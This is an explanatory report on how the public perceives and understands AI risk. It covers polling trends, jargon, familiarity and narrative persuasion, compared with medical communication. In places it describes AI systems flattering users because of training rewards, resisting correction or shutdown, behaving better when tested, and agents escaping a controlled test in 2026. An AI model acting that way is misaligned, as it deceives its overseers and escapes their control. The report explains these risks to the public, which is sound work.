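The attention to AI risk in September 2026 may have been a temporary peak that would shrink once the incidents left the news, or part of a lasting rise in which each wave of events leaves more people worried than the one before. Researchers can test these two possibilities by repeating their questions.

| Measure | Temporary peak | Lasting rise |
|---|---|---|
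| Pew's concern question | Stays near the 50–52% of 2023 to 2026 | Moves clearly above 52% |
| YouGov's extinction question | Returns to the 36–43% of 2024 and 2025 | Stays above the 46% of April 2023 |
| The Observatory's open-ended question | Stops at about 24% or falls | Rises again |
| Searches and news-following | Return to their level before the summer of 2026 | Settle at a higher level |

For Pew, "clearly above" means by at least 2.5 points, which is roughly the margin on the difference between two of its surveys.

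Polls taken after September do not yet show whether opinion of AI has improved or worsened. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% considered AI bad for society and 42% good. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a month earlier, 39% were negative, but half of the respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Among those who chose a side, 78% were negative (39 ÷ 50). The October figure is therefore much higher or much lower than September's, depending on whether undecided respondents are counted, and the difference in method between the polls could account for either change.

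Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that in a Russian poll of 1,800 adults in early November, 59% thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified, while 31% thought them exaggerated. This is evidence that the fear exists outside America, but again, a single poll can't show whether it was growing or fading.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, conducted in February to March and June to July 2026 with the same core questions. A third survey would make it possible to compare responses from before and after the September warnings.

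Existing survey series suggest that an eventful year can change opinion about AI permanently, but that not every change lasts. General unease about AI jumped in 2023 and did not fall back, while fear of extinction fell back and took more than a year to start rising again. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* gives another reason to expect slow change. Its fifth annual survey, which covers 32 countries, found that opinions about AI were changing more slowly than the technology.

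People will probably stop following the news first, because few keep up with any story for months. Concern could last much longer, especially among the young, who were growing more uneasy well before the summer. Further incidents would make it hard to tell a lasting rise from a series of short peaks, because repeated peaks can keep the average high for years. The clearest evidence would come from polls taken after several months without a major incident or warning.

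## How familiarity and plain language affect understanding

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, but using one teaches them little about how an AI system could escape human control. Medical news is easier to follow, because someone who has taken antibiotics already knows most of what they need to understand a story about a new antibiotic.

### Familiarity with the product, the science and the argument

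A person can be familiar with an AI product, the science behind it, or the argument that it is dangerous, without knowing the others. A student who uses ChatGPT every day may not know how its developers trained it. An engineer who trains such systems may never have read the case for existential risk. Someone who has read that case closely may never have used a chatbot.

In medicine, people often learn about a drug, the science behind it and its dangers together. A doctor who prescribes a drug usually names the illness, explains roughly what the drug does and warns of side effects, and the leaflet in the box repeats the warning. By contrast, a chatbot typically comes with a one-line warning that it can make mistakes.

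Using chatbots teaches people about some of their dangers. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in a May 2026 survey that 51% of chatbot users felt lazy at least some of the time when using one, 39% felt they were growing too dependent on it for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Users can notice these harms in themselves, unlike a loss of control over AI.

AI products also affect what people understand by the word "AI". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. A warning that AI could escape human control may therefore make some readers think of a chatbot and others of science fiction.

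### What a newcomer to AI risk has to grasp

Almost everyone has been ill, and most people have seen a doctor look for the cause and prescribe a treatment. Many also know that researchers test new drugs on volunteers before doctors can prescribe them. This background lets a reader understand a headline about a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease without knowing how the drug works.

Few people have a similar outline for the argument that AI could escape human control. To follow it, a newcomer has to understand several claims:

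1. Developers do not write out an AI system's behaviour line by line. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, so they can't simply look up what it has learned.
2. The score only approximates what the developers want. If they reward a chatbot for answers that people rate highly, it may learn to flatter people.
3. AI agents can act on computers, so a fault can lead to harmful actions as well as bad answers.
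4. Staying switched on and gaining access to more computers would help with almost any goal, so a system could resist correction without hating anyone.
5. A system may behave well in tests and differently afterwards.
6. A system could become so capable that people could not stop it even after they noticed the problem.

Researchers disagree about how likely the later steps are, but a reader who misses one of them may see only a conclusion that sounds like a film plot. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of following each of the six claims, independently of the others. The chance of following them all is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The real figure would probably be higher, since someone who understands one claim is more likely to understand the others, but some readers will still get lost at each step of a long argument.

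Other AI risks need much less explanation. A fraudster who uses AI to imitate a relative's voice is a familiar kind of criminal with a new tool, and people have worried for centuries about machines taking jobs. This familiarity may partly explain why more Americans told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own.

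Writers can explain AI risk using some of the outline they use for medicine. The harm corresponds to the disease, a flaw in training to its cause, a safety technique to the treatment, and a test before release to the trial. The comparison is weakest for the trial. Medical researchers can count how many patients recover or die, but no permanent loss of control over AI has happened, so AI researchers can't count cases to see whether a technique prevents it.

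### Use, knowledge and opinion in 2026

Familiarity with AI products has spread quickly. In the February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. The increase is approximate because in 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of them. Rainie and Anderson found a higher figure. In May 2026, 65% of adults said they had used a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

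People also feel they know more about AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about it, up from 64% in 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, while 52% thought it did equal amounts of both. In the Ipsos survey, British adults felt relatively well informed about AI but were divided over its risks and benefits.

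Young Americans use chatbots the most and are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years. The table gives Pew's February results by age, income and gender.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a negative effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 48% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 39% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 38% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% |
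| Middle income | 49% | 42% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% |
| Men | 50% | 36% |
| Women | 47% | 43% |

Something other than chatbot use must account for much of the difference between groups in pessimism about AI. Comparing age groups alone would suggest that using AI makes people pessimistic, but comparing income groups suggests otherwise. Adults under 30 and adults with upper incomes use chatbots at the same rate, yet those under 30 are 15 percentage points more likely to expect harm. Women are also more pessimistic than men, although almost as many use chatbots.

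Older people are less pessimistic about AI, partly because more of them are unsure what effect it will have on society. Among those aged 65 or over, 21% were unsure, compared with 8% of those under 30. The share expecting a positive effect was almost the same in both groups, at 15% and 14%.

People who had heard or read a lot about AI were about as likely to expect a negative effect (39%) as those who had heard a little (41%). Those who had heard a lot were more likely to expect a positive effect (20% to 13%) and less likely to be unsure.

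### Testing whether familiarity breeds support

Twenty years ago, many researchers expected people to view a new technology more favourably as they learned more about it. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, seemed to support this view. Few people had heard much about it, but those who had were much more favourable towards it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), which reports a later experiment, calls this expectation the "familiarity hypothesis".

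In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested how information about nanotechnology affects people's views of its risks and benefits. In December 2006, about 1,850 American adults read a short neutral description of nanotechnology and were asked whether its benefits would outweigh its risks. Before answering, about 350 of them, chosen at random, also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as new medical treatments and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. The other 1,500 or so read only the description.

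Kahan and colleagues compared two separate groups because people who answer the same question before and after reading something may change their answer just to seem open-minded.

Among people who read only the description, 81% of those who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. Giving information to the less familiar group did not make them more positive, as it should have if familiarity had caused this difference. Their average rating stayed at 2.51 on a four-point scale, where higher scores are more favourable.

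Kahan and colleagues had also asked people about their values, and the extra information moved two groups in opposite directions. The overall average did not show this. Hierarchical individualists, who favour free markets and respect established authority, averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it. Egalitarian communitarians, who care more about equality and shared responsibility, averaged 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it. The same two paragraphs of information had widened a small gap between the groups.

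Kahan and colleagues concluded that some people already had values that led them both to learn about nanotechnology and to approve of it. Their survey supported this by finding that people familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and private gun ownership. Learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have made them less worried about guns. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan explains that technology enthusiasts tend to learn about new technologies before other people do.

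The experiment provides stronger evidence against a general rise in support than for a deep split. The groups moved by only 0.16 points each, and the 350 people who read the extra paragraphs were spread across four combinations of values, so a typical group had fewer than 100 people. Kahan and colleagues also used a one-sided statistical test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one. The experiment also can't show how years of news and daily use would affect people, because it tested the effect of only two paragraphs.

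Unlike nanotechnology in 2006, AI is no longer a subject only for enthusiasts. More than 80% of Kahan and colleagues' respondents that year had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, whereas Pew found in February 2026 that 48% of Americans had heard a lot about AI. Many people now use chatbots because their work or studies involve them. If familiarity was once linked to approval because enthusiasts were the ones who knew about a technology, that link should weaken as other people learn about it. The small differences between people who have heard a lot about AI and those who have heard a little are consistent with this.

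Values may still divide people as they learn about AI. In Pew's February survey, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm society, a modest gap, and both parties used chatbots about equally. In September, YouGov found a 24-point gap between the parties in the share who thought AI's risks were very serious. The surveys used different questions, so the gap may not have grown, but Kahan and colleagues' experiment suggests that it would.

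### Why parallel trends do not show that use causes worry

AI use and pessimism about AI both rose between 2025 and 2026, but this does not show that one caused the other. The title of an article by Wilkins (2026), *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, does suggest a causal link. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that in the Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, 27% of Americans had never used AI, down from 33% in April 2025, and 55% thought it did more harm than good in daily life, up from 44%.

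Chatbot use and worry about harm from AI can both rise nationally even if no chatbot user becomes more worried. In the invented example below, 100 people answer the same questions twice. The totals match Pew's figures for chatbot use in 2024 and 2026 and Gallup's figures for perceived harm in 2025 and 2026.

| Number of people | Chatbot use | Think AI does more harm, before | Think AI does more harm, after |
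|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Used throughout | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | Started between surveys | 5 | 5 |
| 51 | Never used | 16 | 24 |

AI use rises from 33% to 49%, and the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rises from 31% to 39%. But none of the people who changed their minds had ever used a chatbot. They might have read about job losses or objected to a data centre near their home.

Earlier figures also count against a simple causal link between use and opinion. According to Pew, the share of Americans who used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31%. Use then rose to 44% in 2026, while opinion turned back towards harm. For use alone to explain both changes, it would have to have made people less worried at first and more worried later.

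Worry about jobs does not closely follow use at work either. In the March poll, 81% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a larger share than in any older generation. But The Decoder reports that 21% of employed people in Generation Z used AI at work, compared with 39% in Generation X. Young people may be more pessimistic because they are looking for their first jobs.

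Using AI may still change individuals' opinions of it. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a source, for example, may well trust AI less. A researcher could measure the effect by giving a random half of a group of non-users free access and some training, then asking everyone the same questions six months later. Because access would be assigned at random, a difference in opinion between the halves would be much stronger evidence of an effect than two trends rising together.

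### How jargon affects interest and understanding

Even people who want to learn about AI risk may give up if the language is too technical. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), Hillary Shulman and colleagues tested how technical words affected 650 American adults. Each person read three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions full of jargon, and the rest read versions in everyday words.

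Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) gives an example of jargon from a paragraph on surgical robots: "This system works because of AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction." The plain version describes programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky.

People who read the jargon reported less interest in science and felt less informed about it and less qualified to discuss it. Shulman argues that this happens because hard words make readers feel they don't belong. The evidence for this is that jargon weakened how much people identified with the scientific community, and weaker identification was associated with lower interest and a weaker sense of understanding.

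Half of the people who read the jargon could hold the mouse over a term to see its definition, but they found the text just as hard to read as the other half did. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) reports how easy the same participants found the text on a seven-point scale. The jargon versions averaged 4.57 and the plain ones 5.27, a fairly large difference of about 0.7 of a standard deviation.

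Participants in the experiment could skip the definitions, so explaining a term within the sentence might work better. Bullock and colleagues measured how readers felt but did not test what they understood. Those feelings probably still affect whether people read the next article. The sample did not represent the whole population.

Bullock and colleagues also found that people who struggled with the text argued against it more and saw the technologies as riskier. A warning about AI risk that is full of jargon might therefore make AI seem more dangerous but also make readers more inclined to dismiss the warning.

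Jargon seems to matter less when people badly need the information. In *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) tested 393 people during the pandemic. Jargon made texts on flood risk and emergency policy harder to read and less persuasive, but not a text about COVID-19. Their explanation is that people were more motivated to understand the pandemic. Readers may also have learned its vocabulary from months of news coverage, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Either would give medicine an advantage, since a frightened patient has a strong reason to learn the name of a disease and will hear it repeatedly.

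Jargon can also make a poor explanation more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one, a circular explanation said that some sweets give off light when crushed because crushing them can produce light. Adding technical phrases to circular explanations like this one raised the average satisfaction score by 0.68 points from a base of 2.81, although the phrases did not make the explanations easier to understand. Invented words had a similar effect.

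People seemed to assume that the jargon filled the gap in an incomplete explanation. Their satisfaction fell when they had to explain the phenomenon themselves. Adding jargon to complete explanations did not increase satisfaction, and replacing plain words with jargon lowered it.

In an online survey of 1,192 people, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* found no sign that easy texts made readers overconfident or less willing to consult an expert, which some researchers worry could happen. Readers of texts with less jargon also thought better of the author's integrity and goodwill.

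### The vocabulary of AI safety

Unlike "laparoscopy", "alignment" is not obviously a technical word. In AI research it means getting a system to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. A newcomer who knows the word from car wheels or political alliances may not realise that they have missed this meaning. They might then feel less shut out than the readers in Shulman's experiment without understanding any more than those readers did.

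The word "misaligned" can also create the kind of false satisfaction that Cruz and Lombrozo describe. "The system deceived its testers because it was misaligned" sounds like an explanation, but it means little more than that the system did something its developers did not want. A useful explanation would describe what the developers rewarded during training and why deception earned a high score.

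Readers interpret "AI safety" differently, even though the words sound plain. The meaning of "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, is easier to guess. But readers can't tell from the term why such a system would be dangerous, and some may take the word for an advertising slogan.

Researchers could test these terms in the same way as surgical jargon. They could randomly assign people to rate their interest in either "AI alignment research" or "research on making AI do what people intend", then ask everyone to explain in their own words what the research involves. The explanations are essential because a familiar-looking term could score well on interest even if most readers misunderstood it.

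### Two technical sentences in plain words

A technical sentence about AI risk might read, "Evaluation awareness in frontier models undermines the validity of pre-deployment safety assessments." A plain version would be, "The most advanced AI systems can sometimes tell when researchers are testing them. If a system behaves better during a test than in normal use, a good result doesn't show that it is safe to release."

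A sentence about a medical trial might read, "In a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial, the intervention reduced all-cause mortality (hazard ratio 0.80)." A plain version would be, "Researchers gave patients either the drug or a dummy pill, chosen by chance, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. Throughout the trial, patients on the drug died at a rate about 20% lower than the others." A careful writer would add numbers that readers can picture. For example, if 10 in 100 patients on the dummy pill died, about 8 in 100 on the drug would have died.

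Both plain versions are longer than the originals, but the AI version still leaves the reader with more work. Most readers of the medical version already know why someone would take a drug and why fewer deaths are good. A reader of the AI version may still wonder why software would behave differently in a test. The writer has to explain that training rewards whatever scores well, and that a system that behaves well only when it detects a test can score as highly as one that always behaves well.

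## How stories draw people to a scientific topic

A story can keep people reading an explanation they would otherwise abandon. Once people have started reading, though, a story persuades them only slightly more than a plain message with the same content. Stories probably help mainly because more people choose to read or watch them. Writers on medicine have a constant supply of true stories about patients, but the gravest danger from AI has had no victims whose stories could be told.

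### What makes a narrative

Dahlstrom (2014), in *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences*, defines a narrative as an account of particular characters over a period of time, in which cause and effect connect the events. If a trial finds that a new drug cuts deaths from heart failure by a fifth, a reporter might turn that finding into a narrative by describing a retired teacher who could no longer climb her stairs, joined the trial and was walking to the shops six months later.

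Readers can apply a finding that a drug works to a particular case, such as their own father's, but they have to infer a general rule from a story about a teacher who recovered after taking it. They also judge a finding by whether it is accurate and a story by whether it seems true to life. One recovery is weak evidence that a drug works, because the teacher might have improved without it, but few readers will consider that. Dahlstrom argues that this is partly why facts rarely counter a story.

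Stories are also easier to take in. In research that Dahlstrom cites, people read narrative text twice as fast as explanatory text and remembered it twice as well, regardless of how familiar or interesting they found the topic. This should help most with subjects readers know little about, such as how an AI system could escape human control.

### Narrative transportation

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes it as a blend of attention, mental imagery and feeling, and suggests three ways it can change beliefs. Absorbed readers may argue less with what they read. The events may feel more like their own experience. Readers may also grow attached to a character and give more weight to that character's experiences.

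People who weigh an argument compare it with what they already know. Someone who reads that AI agents could resist shutdown might think, "Surely an engineer would just unplug the computer." The same person reading a thriller about such an agent is more likely to wonder what happens next.

Green and Brock tested the idea on 97 students. The students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping centre. They answered questions about their beliefs, then rated 15 statements about how absorbed they had been, such as how easily they could picture the events. Green and Brock divided them into a more absorbed and a less absorbed group.

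The more absorbed readers thought stabbings were more common, averaging 11.35 compared with 10.26 on an index built from two questions with eight options each. They also rated the girl more favourably, at 47.96 compared with 43.04 on a 60-point scale. They were more willing to restrict the freedom of psychiatric patients, but this difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

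Green and Brock also tested whether beliefs affected absorption rather than the reverse, since people who already saw the world as violent might have found the story more absorbing. They recorded the beliefs of another 50 students five to nine weeks before the reading, and those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became. In a later experiment with 258 people, Green and Brock used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and readers' beliefs then agreed less with the story. This is the paper's best evidence that absorption itself changes beliefs, because the researchers changed absorption instead of only measuring it.

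The evidence that absorbed readers argue less with a story is weaker. Green and Brock asked the students to list the thoughts they had while reading, but could not sort these into favourable and unfavourable ones as planned, because the students wrote reactions such as "Horrifying" instead of arguments. In a second experiment, highly absorbed readers noticed fewer false notes in the story. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that these readers would have raised objections if they had been less absorbed.

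### How much stories persuade

In health communication, stories persuade only slightly better than other messages. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found an average correlation of r = 0.063 between the use of a story and persuasion. If half of all participants agreed with a message, this correlation would correspond to agreement from about 53% of those who received the story and 47% of those who received the other version.

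The result also varies from one study to the next. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the same data and estimated that the correlation in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.107 and 0.237. A negative value means the plain message is more persuasive than the story. Shen and colleagues found a significant effect for audio and video stories but not for printed ones, whereas O'Keefe and Hoeken found a small but significant advantage for printed stories too (r = 0.055).

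Stories look much more powerful when researchers compare them with no message. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, analysed 77 experimental comparisons of films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants. Compared with people who received no message or an unrelated one, audiences' attitudes moved 0.28 standard deviations towards the story's message, and their behaviour moved 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.28 would turn an even split into about 61% in favour.

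Only 14 of the comparisons tested a story against a non-narrative message with equivalent content. The stories did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few comparisons, a modest advantage could have gone undetected. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of stories may be that they attract large and varied audiences, but they can't test this with their data because the experimenters chose who watched.

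Health entertainment seems to improve people's knowledge more than it changes their behaviour. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) covers 39 trials of programmes such as soap operas with health advice in the plot. The effect was 0.48 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for behaviour. However, the knowledge figure leaves out one study with an unusual result. When that study is included, the effect falls to 0.20 and is no longer statistically significant. Doré and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which can make published results unrepresentative of all the research.

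In the same review, programmes about prevention had an effect of 0.32, while those about giving up a harmful habit had none (−0.01). Doré and colleagues suggest that entertainment may work poorly for threatening subjects because frightened or ashamed viewers become defensive. If they are right, viewers would resist a drama about human extinction more than one about healthy eating.

### The identifiable-victim effect

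People often give more to help one named person than to help many strangers, which psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested this by showing each student one of two charity flyers. Students gave an average of $1.16 after reading about millions of people in need in several African countries, and $2.83 after reading about a girl called Rokia.

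Other students received the same flyers after learning about the effect. The gap in donations closed, but according to The Psychologist, this was because students gave less to the single child, not because they gave more to the larger group.

Few studies find a difference as large as the one between those two flyers. Across 41 comparisons with 15,967 participants, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated an average correlation of only 0.052 between describing an identifiable victim and persuasion. The range of results expected in a new study again included zero, so a charity or campaign can't count on the effect.

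### Patients and AI incidents

A reporter covering a disease can usually find a patient whose life provides all the elements of a story. Reporters can also find these elements in some AI risks, but not in the most serious one.

| Subject | Character | Cause | Sequence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new cancer drug | A patient | A tumour | Diagnosis, trial, treatment | Recovery or death |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | A parent | A criminal with an AI tool | A phone call, panic, a payment | Lost savings |
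| The escape of OpenAI's agents in summer 2026 | Staff at the companies involved | Agents that left a controlled test | A break-in that neither company noticed at first | Discovery and new precautions |
| Permanent loss of control over AI | Nobody yet | A chain of disputed technical steps | Not known | Has never happened |

Journalists can never interview victims of human extinction, so they often write about the people who warn of it. When a researcher at Anthropic resigned in September 2026 over the danger, newspapers could tell a story about one person's decision and the motive behind it. But readers of such a story learn more about the researcher than about how an AI system could escape control.

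Reporters can cover real incidents and personal harms involving AI, and these stories may make people more worried about AI in general. They are less useful for explaining existential risk. A story about a patient leads naturally to the disease and then to research on a cure, but a story about a parent who lost her savings to a fake phone call leads to fraud prevention. A reader could follow the fraud story closely without learning anything about the risk of losing control of AI.

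The 2026 escape is a better story for drawing readers to AI risk, because the agents did something their developer had not intended. But its victims were companies, and stolen access to a computer is harder to picture than an illness. To make readers care, a writer would probably have to follow one engineer through the night of the discovery.

Stories may also help people grasp dangers that are too large or distant to experience. Dahlstrom observes that people best understand events on a human scale, and struggle with anything as large as climate change or as remote as 10,000 years from now. A narrative shows such a subject from one person's point of view. He proposed this as a promising use of stories, but in 2014 he knew of no study that had tested it.

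### Before-and-after tests of articles and videos

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested whether news articles and videos made people more aware of existential risk from AI. It recruited 350 American adults through Prolific and assigned 50 to each of seven items. Before and after reading or watching their item, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

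Two of the seven items were opinion articles from *Time* magazine, one by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the other by Barten and Yampolskiy. Average estimates and concern rose for all seven.

| Item | Rise in average estimated likelihood (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | about 8 | 1.5 |
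| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |
| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |

The Observatory also measured the share of people whose lists showed greater awareness of AI afterwards. It was 52% for *The Economist*, 48% for CNN, CNBC and Yudkowsky's article, and around 30% for each Fox News item.

These results don't show clearly whether articles or videos work better. Fox News is the easiest outlet to compare because the Observatory tested both an article and a video from it. The video raised estimates of likelihood more, the article raised concern slightly more, and the two raised awareness about equally. Across this test and an earlier one from December 2022, longer articles tended to raise awareness more than shorter ones. The link between length and awareness was weaker for videos, and the Observatory says it needs more data to be confident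 of either pattern.

Each group had only 50 people, so the margin of error on the difference between 48% and 30% is about 19 points, and chance could explain the 18-point gap. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 22-point gap between *The Economist* and Fox News, but with seven items to compare, one or two large gaps would not be surprising.

A more serious weakness of the design is that the Observatory describes no control group. People who have just read an article about AI and extinction can easily guess why they are being asked about extinction again. Some may add AI to their list because it is fresh in their minds, or because they think it is the expected answer. A control group could have read an article on another subject and answered the same questions twice. Subtracting any rise in the control group from the rise in the test groups would then have given a fairer estimate of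 the effect.

The second set of answers also came straight after the article or video, so the test can't show whether anyone was still more concerned a week later. The test didn't isolate the effect of storytelling either, because the seven items also differed in outlet, author, length and argument. Researchers could isolate it by writing two versions of an article with the same facts, only one of which follows a character, and randomly assigning each reader to one version.

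### Science fiction as a help and a hindrance

Science fiction helps people picture a danger that nobody has seen. Ron Theusch, a truck driver interviewed for an AP poll story in the Los Angeles Times, described *Terminator* as a film "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. Few people could describe a research paper on AI agents that briefly and expect others to recognise it.

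Labelling a story as fiction may not weaken its influence much. Green and Brock presented "Murder at the Mall" to some students as a newspaper report and to others as a short story from a literary magazine. Both groups were equally absorbed, and their beliefs did not differ significantly. About a third of the students could not correctly recall which version they had read. Even among those who could, the only clear difference was that students who believed the story was fiction thought violence more likely.

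This result may not apply to *Terminator*. A stabbing at a shopping centre is plausible whether or not it happened, but viewers know that killer robots from the future do not exist. Some may therefore treat any warning about AI as equally unreal. Few people in the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey dismissed the danger as science fiction, although others may have thought so without saying it.

Films can also leave viewers with the wrong idea of the danger. Dahlstrom describes interviews in which television writers said they wanted science that was possible, however unlikely. A science consultant for the crime series *CSI* said his team cared more about what could happen than what usually happens. A film about AI needs a villain, and a robot that hates people is easier to put on screen than software that copies itself to help it finish a task. Someone who decides that robots will never hate us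 may then wrongly think they have answered the argument about loss of control.

The familiar image from *Terminator* may also discourage people from acting. Theusch said he had no way to control what happened with AI. One man's sense of powerlessness can't be blamed on the film, but a story in which only a few heroes can stop the machines gives ordinary viewers little idea of what they could do.

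### Why audience size is not persuasion

View counts and book sales measure reach, which matters if the main strength of stories is attracting people. But a view may mean only that someone started a video, and it doesn't show whether they finished it, believed it or already agreed with it. People who buy a book about extinction from AI are probably already more worried than average, so a survey that found its readers more worried than other people would not show that the book had changed their minds.

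In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who watches. Rahmani and colleagues found that productions made mainly to entertain were about as persuasive as those designed to change opinions, and that the effects were similar in size when measured later. A popular film about AI could therefore influence its audience even if it wasn't designed to. But most of the experiments concerned health or prejudice, and the effects tended to be smaller in everyday settings than in laboratories or online.

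A story's effect on national opinion depends on both how many people see it and how much it changes their views. Suppose a film raises the share of its viewers who are concerned about AI from 50% to 61%, and 2% of adults see it. National concern would rise by about 0.2 percentage points (11 × 0.02), too little for an ordinary poll to detect. A hypothetical short video that raised concern among its viewers by only 2 points but reached 30% of adults would raise national concern by 0.6 points.

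### Whether vivid stories mislead about probability

Critics of storytelling in science object that it distorts people's sense of what is likely. Dahlstrom gives television violence as an example. Fewer than 1% of Americans are victims of violent crime, but about 70% of shows on the broadcast networks have characters who commit or suffer violence. Heavy viewers tend to see the world as more dangerous than it is. Anxious people may also stay at home and watch more television, so the programmes may not be the only cause.

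A detailed story about AI could also mislead by making its ending seem inevitable. Dahlstrom points out that a chain of cause and effect does this even when events could have gone differently. Suppose a scenario for losing control of AI has four steps, each with a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have. The whole scenario has about a 6% chance of happening (0.5⁴), but a novelist who tells it has to show all four steps happening.

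Dahlstrom and Scheufele (2018), in *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling*, call storytelling "agnostic to truth" because a false story can be as gripping as an accurate one. One argument for scientists using stories anyway is that if they refuse, they leave a popular form to people who may care less about evidence. But stories told by scientists can still mislead.

Writers on medicine can mislead readers less by choosing a typical case. If most patients on a drug improve slightly, a story about a slight improvement is more honest than one about a miraculous recovery. Writers on existential risk can't do this, because no past cases show what is typical. They can only present a scenario as one possibility and say how much experts disagree about its likelihood.

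Adding statistics to a story can make people feel more at risk, but it doesn't necessarily help them judge the risk accurately. According to *Vaccine communication*, a review of research on how to talk about vaccines, messages that combined a story with statistics about the virus HPV made people feel more at risk than either did alone. Dahlstrom reports that when a news item contains both an example and statistics, people's impressions lean towards the example, even if the statistics contradict it.

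Dahlstrom and Scheufele recommend telling stories about how scientists find things out, according to *Confronting climate change in the age of denial*. For AI safety, such a story might follow a researcher who suspects that a system behaves better when it detects a test, designs a way to check, and gets a result she did not expect. It has a character, a cause, a sequence and an outcome, and it can include the researcher's doubts and still work as a story. It would probably attract fewer people than a story about killer robots, but its readers would learn what the evidence is and how uncertain it remains.

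## How personal stakes affect attention

People usually pay closer attention to a danger that could soon reach them or their families. Cancer is such a danger for nearly everyone. AI threatens some people's jobs or children, and people respond more strongly to messages about these harms than to warnings of human extinction, even though extinction would kill them too. Research on personal relevance and psychological distance helps explain why.

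### Personal relevance and careful thinking

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued that people think harder about a message when it affects them. In simplified form, their "elaboration likelihood model" has four steps:

1. Someone hears a message and judges whether it matters to them personally.
2. If it does, and they have the time and knowledge to follow it, they weigh its arguments.
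3. If it doesn't, they rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert.
4. Opinions that people reach by weighing arguments tend to last longer and to predict their behaviour better.

In 1981 Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested how personal stakes affect attention by telling American students about a proposal to make undergraduates pass an extra exam before graduating. Some heard that the exam might start the next year, and others that it might start in ten years, long after they had left. Strong arguments persuaded students much more than weak ones when the exam could affect them. The other students paid more attention to whether the proposal came from a national commission or a class of school pupils.

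Personal relevance makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. It can also make people defensive. In a 1992 study by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken, women who drank coffee were harder to convince than other women that caffeine was linked to a breast condition.

A patient who reads about a drug trial for her own illness has good reason to check how many people the drug helped. Someone who thinks extinction from AI doesn't concern them is more likely to judge a warning by who gives it, and may never consider the argument.

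### Psychological distance

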